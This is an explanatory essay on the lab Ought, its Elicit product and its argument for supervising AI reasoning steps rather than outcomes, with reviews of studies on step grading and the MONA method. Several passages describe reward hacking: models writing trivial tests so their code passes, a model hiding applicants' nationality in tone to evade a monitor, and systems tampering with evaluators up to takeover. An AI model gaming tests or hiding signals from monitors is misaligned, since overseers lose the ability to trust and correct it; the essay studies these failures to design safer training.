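# Ought's Case for Advancing AI That Supports Human Reasoning First

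## Ought, Elicit and the outline of the argument

Ought is a small American non-profit research lab that worked, mostly between 2017 and 2023, on using machine learning to support human reasoning. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a cognitive scientist, founded the lab. Jungwon Byun, who had run growth at the online lender Upstart, joined him around 2019, and he now counts her as a co-founder. Ought's best-known product is Elicit, a research assistant for finding and analysing academic papers. Elicit has belonged to a separate company since 2023.

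Ought also argued for advancing AI's ability to support human reasoning first. It expected help with reasoning, long-range planning and deliberation to lag behind abilities that are easier to train unless someone set out to advance it. To address this, Ought proposed building AI from small, understandable reasoning steps and supervising those steps instead of the final results.

### From dialogue research to a company

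The question behind Ought, how machine learning could help people think, already appears in the lab's early writing. Stuhlmüller (2017) asked it in *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, using conversation as the test case. Dialogue systems of the time predicted the next utterance directly from the transcript so far. In a conversation that needs real thought, such as a doctor working out a treatment, the program then has to learn all the intermediate reasoning from examples that show none of it. Stuhlmüller proposed that the program keep notes in an outline and learn to predict the next small edit to them. People could also read the outline and step in where the program fell short.

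Ought's first large grant came from Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on risks from advanced AI. It recommended $525,000 in general support and said the new organisation's mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised the funder, also gave a grant, and the two grants were meant to cover up to three new staff. Open Philanthropy thought the research was important and neglected, and it trusted Christiano's judgement, but it had so far seen only "minor indications" of Ought's competence. In its update for the first half of 2018, Ought reported Open Philanthropy's grant and the tax authority's approval of its charitable status.

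Language models could not yet do the work Ought had in mind, so people stood in for them. Byun described the set-up in Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 podcast interview with both founders. One participant read a whole text and played a very capable AI, and another, who had seen much less of the text, evaluated the first one's work. In the second half of 2018 alone, Ought ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments on splitting problems between people.

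Ought ended this line of experiments in late 2019 and turned to forecasting. It wrote Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool, and Ergo, a code library for forecasters. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains the choice. Judgmental forecasts rest on human intuition, and people need them where the right data for training a model do not exist, as with a geopolitical crisis or the launch of a new business. Elicit let users break a question into parts, attach probabilities to ranges of answers and see the resulting curve. Ought valued the tool for its own sake and as a way to test handing thinking over to machines in a domain without fast feedback.

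The forecasting tool did not last long. After a few months, Byun told Latent Space, the team realised that forecasters struggled more with the preliminary research than with the probabilities. GPT-3, the general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could help with that research. By December 2020, according to *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, Ought was offering forecasters automated searches for publications and datasets, and users could define new actions by typing in a few examples. People who signed up for the broader research assistant that followed kept asking for help with literature reviews. The founders had considered that task at the outset but passed over it because they expected many others to build tools for it.

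In April 2022 Ought published its theory of change, an explanation of how its work was supposed to do good. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the argument at length, *The Plan for Elicit* covers the product, and a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum summarizes both. At the time, about 1,500 people used Elicit each month. By August, when Ought's staff answered questions in its *AMA*, Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users, more than 45,000 people had tried it, and the team had ten members.

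On 25 September 2023 the board of Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the company, transferred most of its staff and kept an equity stake. Three board members without interests in the new company (Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt) used an independent valuation to help make the decision. They reasoned that a company could raise money and grow in a way Ought could not, and that the stake made the sale prudent for Ought on financial grounds alone. Elicit started with more than 200,000 monthly users and $9 million in seed funding, led by the venture fund Fifty Years. In February 2025 it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million and reported more than 400,000 monthly users.

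On its home page in autumn 2026, Elicit claims to be trusted by a much larger number, "over 5 million researchers". That figure has no stated period and looks like a running total, so it does not continue the monthly series. The product now searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, and since August 2026 its main feature has been a research agent, a program that carries out long investigations by itself and writes cited reports. Stuhlmüller is chief executive and Byun chief operating officer, according to Elicit's *Our team*. Academics remain the largest group of users, but the company has also moved into the drug industry. In June 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, another podcast interview with the founders, said seven of the top 20 life-sciences companies were customers.

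Ought still formally exists. It describes itself as a "product-driven research lab" and accepts donations, but the newest entry in its *Updates* is about the spin-off. The board had expected Ought to operate minimally for a few years, and thought it might restart if Elicit returns profits to its investors.

### Training on a score, and what alignment means

The argument depends on how developers train AI systems. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. The developer runs the model on examples, computes a score for what comes out, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. Write θ for the weights, L(θ) for the loss (a score where lower is better) and η for a small step size. Each round of training then replaces θ with

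θ − η∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L(θ) measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. After enough rounds, a model that began with random output can write an essay or play chess.

The score depends on the training method. In imitation learning, it measures how closely the output matches what people did. GPT-3 was trained this way, to predict the next word of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played huge numbers of games, and each soon ended in a win or a loss that determined the reward. Both methods adjust the weights to raise the score, whether or not the reasons behind a good score are sound.

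Many systems have several parts, and end-to-end training adjusts them all together to improve one overall score. Ought's example is MuZero, a later DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games to copy or built-in rules. It has three networks. The first turns the observed board into an internal state, the second takes a state and a move and computes the next state, and the third takes a state and estimates its value and the best moves. The second network looks like a model of how the game works, and a developer could have trained it as one by checking its predicted boards against real ones. MuZero's training instead adjusts all three networks jointly for good play and consistency with each other, so the internal state need not correspond to a board position a person would recognise.

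Ought calls a system *outcome-based* if it is trained as a whole on how its final results score. A *process-based* system consists of steps that people can understand, and its developers judge each step by how well it does its own job. For example, a developer building a process-based system to answer questions might train one network to write search queries, another to pick relevant extracts and a third to summarise them, each on human examples or feedback for that job alone. Ought treats the two types as ends of a spectrum and expects most real systems to fall between them.

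In this debate, an AI system is aligned if it does what people actually want and keeps doing so as it takes over more of the work. A good score does not guarantee alignment because, as Ought said in its August 2022 question session, a training signal cannot distinguish a system with the right intent from one that fakes it during training. Ought saw a mild version of this problem in its own product. Its engineers gave GPT-3 a paper's abstract and asked for a one-sentence answer to a researcher's question. The model sometimes made things up, even though the abstract contained everything it needed and it could have simply copied the best sentence. *The Plan for Elicit* describes this as "capable but unaligned". Further training on example answers made the sentences more relevant but at first made the fabrication worse.

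### The case in five premises

Ought spread its reasoning over several posts and never numbered all of it in one place. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. AI improves fastest where results are quick and easy to measure. Training needs either a large stock of relevant data or fast feedback, and so developers find it much easier to build systems that keep people watching videos, or that predict the next 30 minutes, than systems that predict the next 30 years.

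2. The tasks that matter most for handling advanced AI are not like that. Ought's list has forecasting over decades, policy, personal and institutional planning, and alignment research itself. These are *long-horizon tasks*, whose results people learn only much later or never, and outcome data for them range from expensive to impossible to get.

3. Supervising the steps of the work makes such tasks reachable, and it is also safer. A person can judge today whether a step in a forecast is sound, even if the event lies decades off. And a system that nobody trains on an outcome measure has no such measure to game.

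4. Hard reasoning can be split into steps of this kind. Ought's term is *factored cognition*: solving a hard problem by dividing it into small subproblems, each handled by someone or something with little context. The question of whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, breaks down into smaller questions about placebos and about who knew what.

5. Early choices of architecture are hard to reverse. Ought calls a way of building AI that is hard to leave once it has taken hold an *attractor*, and it considers outcome-based training the stronger attractor of the two. Process-based methods therefore have to be good enough before the most powerful systems settle into a design.

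From these Ought concluded that developers should push toward process-based training now.

Premises 1 and 2 give the reason to intervene. They concern what Ought calls *differential capabilities*, meaning how good AI is at one kind of task relative to another. Ought wanted AI to improve more at research, planning and forecasting the far future, and less at persuading people, holding their attention or building military robots. Someone could share that goal but prefer another approach, such as finding better outcome measures for slow tasks. Ought's remedy also needs premises 3 and 4, and it depends most on premise 4. Ought calls reducing long tasks to short and independently meaningful ones "the fundamental problem to solve". Premise 5 makes the case urgent, because without it developers could wait until outcome-based systems caused trouble and then change course.

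### Two tests of success

In the same April 2022 post, Ought named two conditions for counting its work a success. One is that Elicit "radically increases the amount of good reasoning in the world". For experts, this means advancing the frontier of their fields. For everyone else, it means making well-reasoned decisions possible for people who lack the tools, training, time or energy to reach them alone. The post does not define "good reasoning", but Elicit later described it as reasoning that reliably arrives at true beliefs and good decisions.

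The other condition is that Elicit should work internally as a scalable system, built from task breakdowns that people can understand and supervised on its process. Building it this way should help the field learn something about safe designs for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do). In its update for the second half of 2018, Ought used "scalable" for approaches that become more helpful as machine learning or computing power improves, without needing more data from people.

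User numbers measure adoption, so they don't settle either question, as Ought knew. In its February 2022 survey, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit went away, above the 40% that technology companies usually aim for. *The Plan for Elicit* treats this as a sign of value, but also calls Elicit's impact so far on the world's reasoning and on the case for process-based design "understandably small", and looks ahead to a time when Ought could make stronger claims.

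Ought described the two conditions as intertwined, because it was betting that a process-based design would also make the better product. But meeting one condition doesn't always help meet the other. Sometimes the best way to improve a product is to use a bigger model, as Ought conceded in the August 2022 session, and sometimes the most useful feature provides no insight into alignment. The staff member who wrote that answer thought Ought had balanced the two well so far, but guessed that this would be harder in a for-profit company, which Elicit became thirteen months later.

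## Why help with reasoning should advance first

Differential capabilities are about how fast some AI capabilities advance relative to others, and leave open how fast AI as a whole should advance. Ought assumed that the amount of machine thinking in the world would grow anyway, and wanted to "channel this growth toward good reasoning". People who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up could both accept that, at any given speed, AI should be better at planning than at manipulation. Ought expected planning to lag without a deliberate effort to advance it.

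### Why thinking might fall behind

Ought's *Our Mission* attributes the expected gap to machine learning's need for a well-defined task, plenty of data and a clear objective. In Go, for example, the task is to play the game, the data are recorded human games, and the objective is to win.

Ought saw problems with the task, the data and the objective when the aim is to help someone think. For the task, it was unclear how a person and a program should work together. The data were poor because thinking happens mostly in people's heads. A recording can capture what someone read and concluded, but the steps in between were too complex for the algorithms of the time to infer. The objective is remote because people want thinking for the better plans and outcomes it leads to. Those come late and rarely, so a program gets few rewards to learn from. Someone who thinks hard about changing careers makes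 one decision, waits years to see how it turns out and never sees how the alternative would have gone.

Ought expected machine learning to be of some help with reasoning. It can find patterns in data on why some cities prosper or why people age, and automation can free up time to think. But Ought saw little evidence that machine learning would come to help with understanding and reflection as much as with driving cars. It considered this gap a serious loss, partly because it thought many social conflicts could give way to collaboration if people better understood their own values, each other's, and the likely effects of policies.

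Two of these obstacles have since shrunk. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people write out their reasoning, and typed conversation has proved a workable way to get help with almost any question. Late and sparse rewards are still a problem, and the rest of Ought's argument depends on this problem.

Christiano, an Ought board member and donor by 2019, made a similar argument that year about delegation between people. He observed that it is easier to get someone to run a conference that attendees will rate highly than one that helps them figure out how to get what they actually want, because the ratings come in at once and the real benefit is hard to see. He thought Ought's work on judging complex answers would probably help AI that deals with long-term challenges more than AI that designs new technologies or manipulates people, even if the work was not critical for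 alignment. He was more confident that the delegation problem was real than that the field's understanding of alignment was correct. A reader who doubts the alignment half of Ought's case can therefore still accept this half.

Elicit later restated the mission as "scale up good reasoning". Its examples include Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence, the reports of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding records who start from how often similar events have happened and then adjust for the case at hand. Elicit considers work like this rare. In its view, investors more often follow the herd, courts use evidence selectively, and political pressure and vested interests shape how governments prepare for pandemics.

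The worry also changed. In *Our Mission*, Ought feared that AI would contribute little to thinking. Elicit expects AI to reason like humans, but at superhuman quality and quantity, within 2 to 20 years, and thinks machines could then do most thinking. It fears that much of that thinking will be bad, because developers find it easier to train systems whose output looks persuasive or impressive than systems whose output is well reasoned. The existence of capable models doesn't refute this version of the argument, but this version is harder to test because someone has to tell good reasoning from reasoning that only looks good.

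### What a tool has to do: an invented example

Suppose that powerful AI is ten years away at the current pace of capabilities research, the work that makes AI able to do more. A new tool multiplies the speed of capabilities research by c and the speed of safety research by s. Powerful AI then arrives after 10/c years, and by that time safety researchers have done

s × (10/c)

years' worth of work at the old pace. The amount depends only on the ratio s/c. The table applies this to three invented tools.

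| Safety research | Capabilities research | Change in ratio | Powerful AI arrives after | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faster | 10% faster | +18% | 9.1 years | 11.8 years' worth |
| 20% faster | 20% faster | none | 8.3 years | 10 years' worth |
| 10% faster | 30% faster | −15% | 7.7 years | 8.5 years' worth |

The tool that speeds up both fields by 20% gains nothing for safety research and brings powerful AI 20 months sooner. Even the tool that favours safety brings it 11 months sooner. It is worth losing those 11 months if safety research is the main thing the world lacks. But laws, treaties and public debate also take time, and a research tool may not speed them up much. Ought hoped to help with policy as well, but parliaments would still need time to debate and vote, even with better analysis.

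For the argument to hold, a tool that supports reasoning has to help safety research, or whatever else deserves to come first, more than it helps capabilities research, and by enough to make up for the lost time. It also has to add something to what other companies would have built anyway.

### Who gains from better reasoning

In the August 2022 question session, one participant doubted that Ought could favour good uses at all. The participant argued that open-ended reasoning is about the most general problem-solving ability anyone could aim for, and that someone could use it to plan military robots. Ought answered that every tool has some use outside its main purpose, but is unlikely to be as useful there as a tool made for the job. It agreed that misuse was a concern and said it could monitor and restrict use. It also considered misuse easier to address than alignment, because misuse resembles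 problems people already deal with.

This reply works better for the Elicit of 2022 than for the product Ought planned. A program that searches abstracts and summarises trials is a poor tool for designing weapons. But Ought's roadmap ended in a general-purpose reasoning assistant for any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions, and almost any use of such an assistant would fall within its main purpose. Preventing misuse would then depend mostly on restricting access.

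A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that Elicit's users might include companies, militaries and governments that are less careful or less altruistic than Ought would like. Ought replied that it wanted less careful people to use Elicit because they would notice more unintended consequences with it than without it, and added that "we're all less careful actors right now". It said it would favour more altruistic users when deciding whom to work with and give access to.

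The commenter remained uneasy, writing that important actors rarely care enough about large risks, even those that people can predict reasonably well, such as pandemics. Elicit's own account of bad pandemic policy supports this, because it cites vested interests and political pressure, which are not mistakes in reasoning. An official who already knows that a policy is bad gains little from a clearer explanation of why. Better reasoning helps where harm comes from error, but Ought didn't estimate how much of the harm does. It called its view a current guess and promised to change its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits.

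The same commenter asked whether Elicit would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Ought expected Elicit to reduce overall existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, by leading to more and better thinking about such risks and by moving machine learning toward designs that are easier to align. Ought granted that Elicit would also contribute something to capabilities, but argued that if this contribution were large, Elicit would have to be extremely useful, and should then be extremely useful for safety too.

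A tool can help safety research and other AI research in equal proportion, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Ought needed safety research to benefit more, and planned to do this by focusing on safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work. It admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". One user reported in 2022 that Elicit was far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment, because much alignment research appeared on two web forums that Elicit didn't seem to cover.

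Eli Lifland, a former Ought employee, made a related complaint in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), a review of the field he wrote with Thomas Larsen. Lifland was fairly optimistic about using AI to speed up alignment research or to better evaluate policies meant to help with alignment. But he found Elicit "too broadly advertised to all researchers", since he didn't know whether speeding up science in general was good or bad. He would have preferred a version aimed at alignment and perhaps other research on the long-term future.

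Ought aimed for a broad audience because it thought the best outcome was a widely adopted product that helps everyone think through the consequences of their actions. Lifland's version is more likely to work if the aim is to change the ratio between safety and capabilities research, because its users are the people the tool is supposed to favour. The broad version works only if better reasoning makes most people's decisions safer. Elicit has stayed broad, and its move into the drug industry fits the mission of scaling up good reasoning better than it fits Lifland's proposal.

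Another participant in the August session raised confirmation bias, since a better search tool could make it easier for people to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Ought replied that some people end up with one-sided evidence by accident, because careful reasoning takes time. To help them, Elicit looked for papers with different conclusions and displayed these as possible critiques when a user opened a paper. It also didn't rank papers higher for being cited more, so that users might find work by less famous authors. Ought conceded that, for the time being, Elicit might help people who want one-sided evidence slightly more than other tools did, but expected this difference to disappear as other search tools adopted language models. Better tools would also make misleading arguments easier to expose.

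Ought considered its first users, professional researchers, relatively immune to accidental bias because they care about correct reasoning. That is a generous view, and Elicit's later list of bad reasoning includes researchers who manipulate or hide data. Ought also cited features in its reply, but no measurements of whether they gave users a more balanced view. In the same session, it said it would probably evaluate Elicit's usefulness more formally at some point, such as with a randomised trial.

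### The lag in 2026

Forecasting, which Ought once chose as a test case, has changed the most. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one more than 90% of the time. People still hold the top four places when Metaculus ranks people and bots individually.

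Other comparisons have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, and its July 2026 announcement is titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his judgement from a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake, but on 20 August a bot led that summer's Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and machines.

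However, these forecasts cover shorter periods than the ones Ought had in mind. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Developers can score answers to such questions within months and improve their bots. The results therefore fit Ought's premise that AI improves where feedback is quick, but they count against its broader doubt that machine learning would help much with thinking. Nobody can yet check whether the bots' skill extends to forecasts for 2050.

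Judging research proposals is a task without such feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. A model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them, four per question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair a researcher had a clear preference and was highly confident in it. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the weakest about 41%, compared with 50% for guessing.

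Baig and colleagues found that part of the reason was how the models read the proposals. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

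The gap is real but imprecise, because with so few pairs each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction. Even the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time before discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that each researcher spent around ten minutes per proposal. The commenter thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models had too few resources as well.

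AI does much better at research when success is measured by a number. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten problems in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses that put AI above a human expert baseline in taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. On *TASTE*, where expert opinion was the standard, models did worse than humans.

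Two studies found different weaknesses in AI-generated research ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers each field published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions a field works on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it went on to pursue. Hall and Myers found nearly the reverse in their test, which covered political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The results may conflict because the studies used different standards. *IdeaTaste* would give no credit to an excellent proposal that was unlike anything its field published the next year.

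Everyday professional work shows a gap too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The results suggest that the lag exists, but in work whose quality people can't readily check, as Ought's later emphasis on missing outcomes implies, rather than in matters of thought generally. *Our Mission* had contrasted matters of thought with tasks such as driving and translation. Mathematics takes a great deal of thought, yet by 2026 AI was solving important open problems in it, and mathematicians can check a proof. None of these tests measures persuasion or holding attention, so they don't show whether reasoning has fallen behind the abilities Ought most wanted held back.

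The forecasting record also gives reason not to assume that any gap is permanent, since a 20-point deficit nearly vanished within a year. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap they report. A temporary lag could still matter for Ought's purposes if people have to make their most important decisions about AI while it lasts.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, starts from much the same premise as Ought and recommends a different remedy. AI companies automate the capabilities tasks that come with an easily checked number, so people who want AI to improve as quickly at safety research should build more such measures for it. Human researchers would still decide which measures matter, and frmsaul accepts that some problems resist this treatment. *TASTE* gives an idea of the price. Its schedule comes to about 90 hours of expert time for 92 usable pairs,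 or roughly an hour for each. And those hours bought a record of which proposals researchers preferred, which may differ from which research would have worked.

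## Supervising how an answer is reached, not how it turns out

Better measures are one remedy for tasks that are hard to score. Ought proposed judging the work that leads to a result instead of training on the result.

MuZero, the game-playing program that DeepMind trained end to end, is at the outcome end of Ought's spectrum. Ought's example for the process end is the everyday question of whether iron supplements will help or hurt the person asking. Someone answering it carefully first settles what kind of iron and which benefits they mean, then searches for papers. For each study, they check whether the participants were similar to them, whether it was a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. They discard the studies that fail a check and summarise the rest. If none remain, they broaden the question and search again.

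A mistake in one of these steps is visible right away. Anyone can see that a study of pregnant women is weak evidence of how iron will affect a male cyclist, without waiting to see how he does. Ought compared this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it.

Many designs mix the two approaches. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, worked in recognisable stages but learned its search strategy from ratings of its final answers. Ought also accepted that any neural network is partly outcome-based, because training sets the numbers in each layer to whatever makes the whole network perform well. A process-based system built from neural networks therefore still has opaque parts, and the aim is to keep them small.

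### Why this might be safer

Nobody knows how to write down a goal such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so developers train on substitutes, like user ratings, that measure whether things seem good. For a weak system, actually being good is often the easiest way to seem good. A more capable system could instead tamper with a sensor or corrupt the institution that evaluates it. Ought expected that if these methods became the easier way to get a high score, systems would eventually learn to use them in training, and that this could end in AI taking over.

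Process-based training removes the overall score as a target. If developers train a search module only on whether its searches are good, it is not rewarded when the finished report pleases a customer, so training does not encourage it to find other ways of pleasing customers.

In its August 2022 question session, Ought added two reasons why the parts of a system should be easier to align than the whole. First, smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed and are easier for researchers to inspect. Second, better-specified tasks make it easier to collect plenty of feedback on the cases a part will handle. For example, people can check thousands of times whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. Such tasks also make it easier to test a part with inputs chosen to make it fail.

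The participant who asked about this worried that the parts might be misaligned anyway, and that the assembled system might be very effective at something nobody meant. Ought's answer works better for the parts than for the whole system. Even if every step of the iron review goes perfectly, the advice could be harmful if no step checks whether the person already stores too much iron. Ought called its approach "safety by construction" in its 2022 post, but its claim in the session was more modest. It didn't expect to avoid end-to-end training completely, and thought that reducing it would help at the margin.

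A commenter on the LessWrong version of Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* doubted that systems made of understandable parts are easier to keep safe once they become complex. The commenter expected to be better at predicting the failures of a model trained for a known outcome than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying outcomes better. The concern about large systems is fair, although an engineer can at least test one function of a program separately.

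### Three methods with one name

Researchers use the term "process supervision" for three methods that protect against different things. Ought's method, *composition*, builds a system from small parts to limit the amount of computation nobody can interpret. *Step grading* scores the reasoning a single model writes down. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", places no limits on how the model reasons but rewards each proposed action before its consequences occur.

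*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first large comparison of outcome and process training, and it cited Ought's post for the distinction. It studied step grading and the closely related method of imitating worked solutions. The researchers trained a DeepMind language model on grade-school maths problems, counted wrong final answers, and had people check the solutions with right answers for flawed steps. One model correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but one step in its reasoning was that there are two days in a day.

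In the table, a grader is a second model that scores solutions. In the first two rows, the final answer is the most common one among 96 attempts, and in the other rows a grader helps choose it.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers, with a grader choosing | 16.6% | 12.4% |
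| Imitation, with a grader choosing | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a grader trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a grader trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as imitation and needed far less human writing. But more of those right answers, an estimated 19.8%, rested on bad reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both raters had to spot the flaw, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

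The last two rows complicate a simple contrast between process and outcome. A grader trained only on final answers did as well as one trained on people's judgements of steps. The scores from the grader trained on final answers agreed with the step judgements more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. They warned that this may be specific to maths, where bad steps rarely help to reach the right answer. By contrast, an assistant may get better ratings by manipulating its users.

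OpenAI researchers then tried step grading with harder problems and much more human feedback. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 judgements of individual steps and trained a grader to estimate the probability that each step is correct. The grader's score for a whole solution is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

so ten steps that are each 95% likely to be right give a score of about 60%. A separate model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the grader picked one. Its picks were right on 78.2% of 500 competition-level problems. On 234 questions from newer science and maths exams, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers.

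Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. They thought Uesato's team had found no such advantage in final answers because that team used less feedback on individual steps. Models have long since surpassed the scores in both studies. The 2023 study also left a safety question open. It never used the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it couldn't show whether such training would improve the model's reasoning or teach it to fool the grader.

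### Approval before the consequences

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a different kind of process-based supervision in 2022, citing Ought's post and crediting the idea mainly to Christiano. Steven Byrnes, an independent alignment researcher, recounts in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) that he needed a 7,000-word exchange with Karnofsky to understand it. In Karnofsky's version, the AI may think for hours in a way nobody can read, as long as it has no contact with the outside world. It then proposes an action. People audit some of these proposals without carrying them out, and the resulting training signal changes only the thinking since the previous action.

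Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the approach into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

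In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the first reward alone, which is 0.9 either way, so it does not favour easy tests. Consistent with this, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards in the actual experiment, but MONA's programs did better on good tests that the researchers had kept back.

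In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, which the monitor missed. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

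Both training methods used the same rewards for each step, so these experiments separate the effect of MONA from the effect of grading each step. Grading every step didn't prevent cheating when rewards from later steps still influenced earlier steps. The hidden signal returned when the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model went on to decide the loan.

The language-model experiments had only two steps each. MONA can't stop cheating that fits within a single step, such as flattering the user or writing code that just prints the expected results. It also makes the AI miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of the time. Byrnes agreed that the approach solves the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding harmful actions, but expected its drawbacks to be enormous. For example, if an AI designing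 an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier about the temperature used to treat its steel, an auditor may have to redo much of the design work to know whether the question is worth asking.

### What happens between the steps

Byrnes also objected to the term "process-based", calling it "almost a shell game". An AI asked to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor used in some self-driving cars, might think, print a step, then think again and print another. Each printed step is the outcome of thinking that people can't see, even though the steps together look like a process they can follow. The AI could use that hidden thinking to plan how to mislead its auditors.

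Byrnes noted that Ought's version might escape the objection, because it seemed to depend on limiting hidden computation. A language model does a fixed amount of computation before it produces the next word or part of a word, and this may be too little to devise and carry out a harmful plan. Byrnes was open to this argument, but he doubted that an AI limited tightly enough to reassure him could do much useful work. His criticism assumes that future AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and he warned that it might not apply to language models.

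Today's leading models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for them to hide a plan from supervisors. The computation behind each word is still limited, so a long plan has to appear in the text in some form. But people can't rely on the text to mean what it appears to mean. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that written steps need not match a model's internal reasoning, and in the loan experiment a readable summary carried a hidden message.

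Training on outcomes adds to the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model mainly by rewarding correct final answers in maths and programming, without grading the steps. The model's score on a difficult maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Such a model partly resembles MuZero. Its reasoning looks like a series of meaningful steps, but training rewards those steps for leading to the right answer, whatever their content. It is also one large model, whereas Ought wanted small models with narrow jobs.

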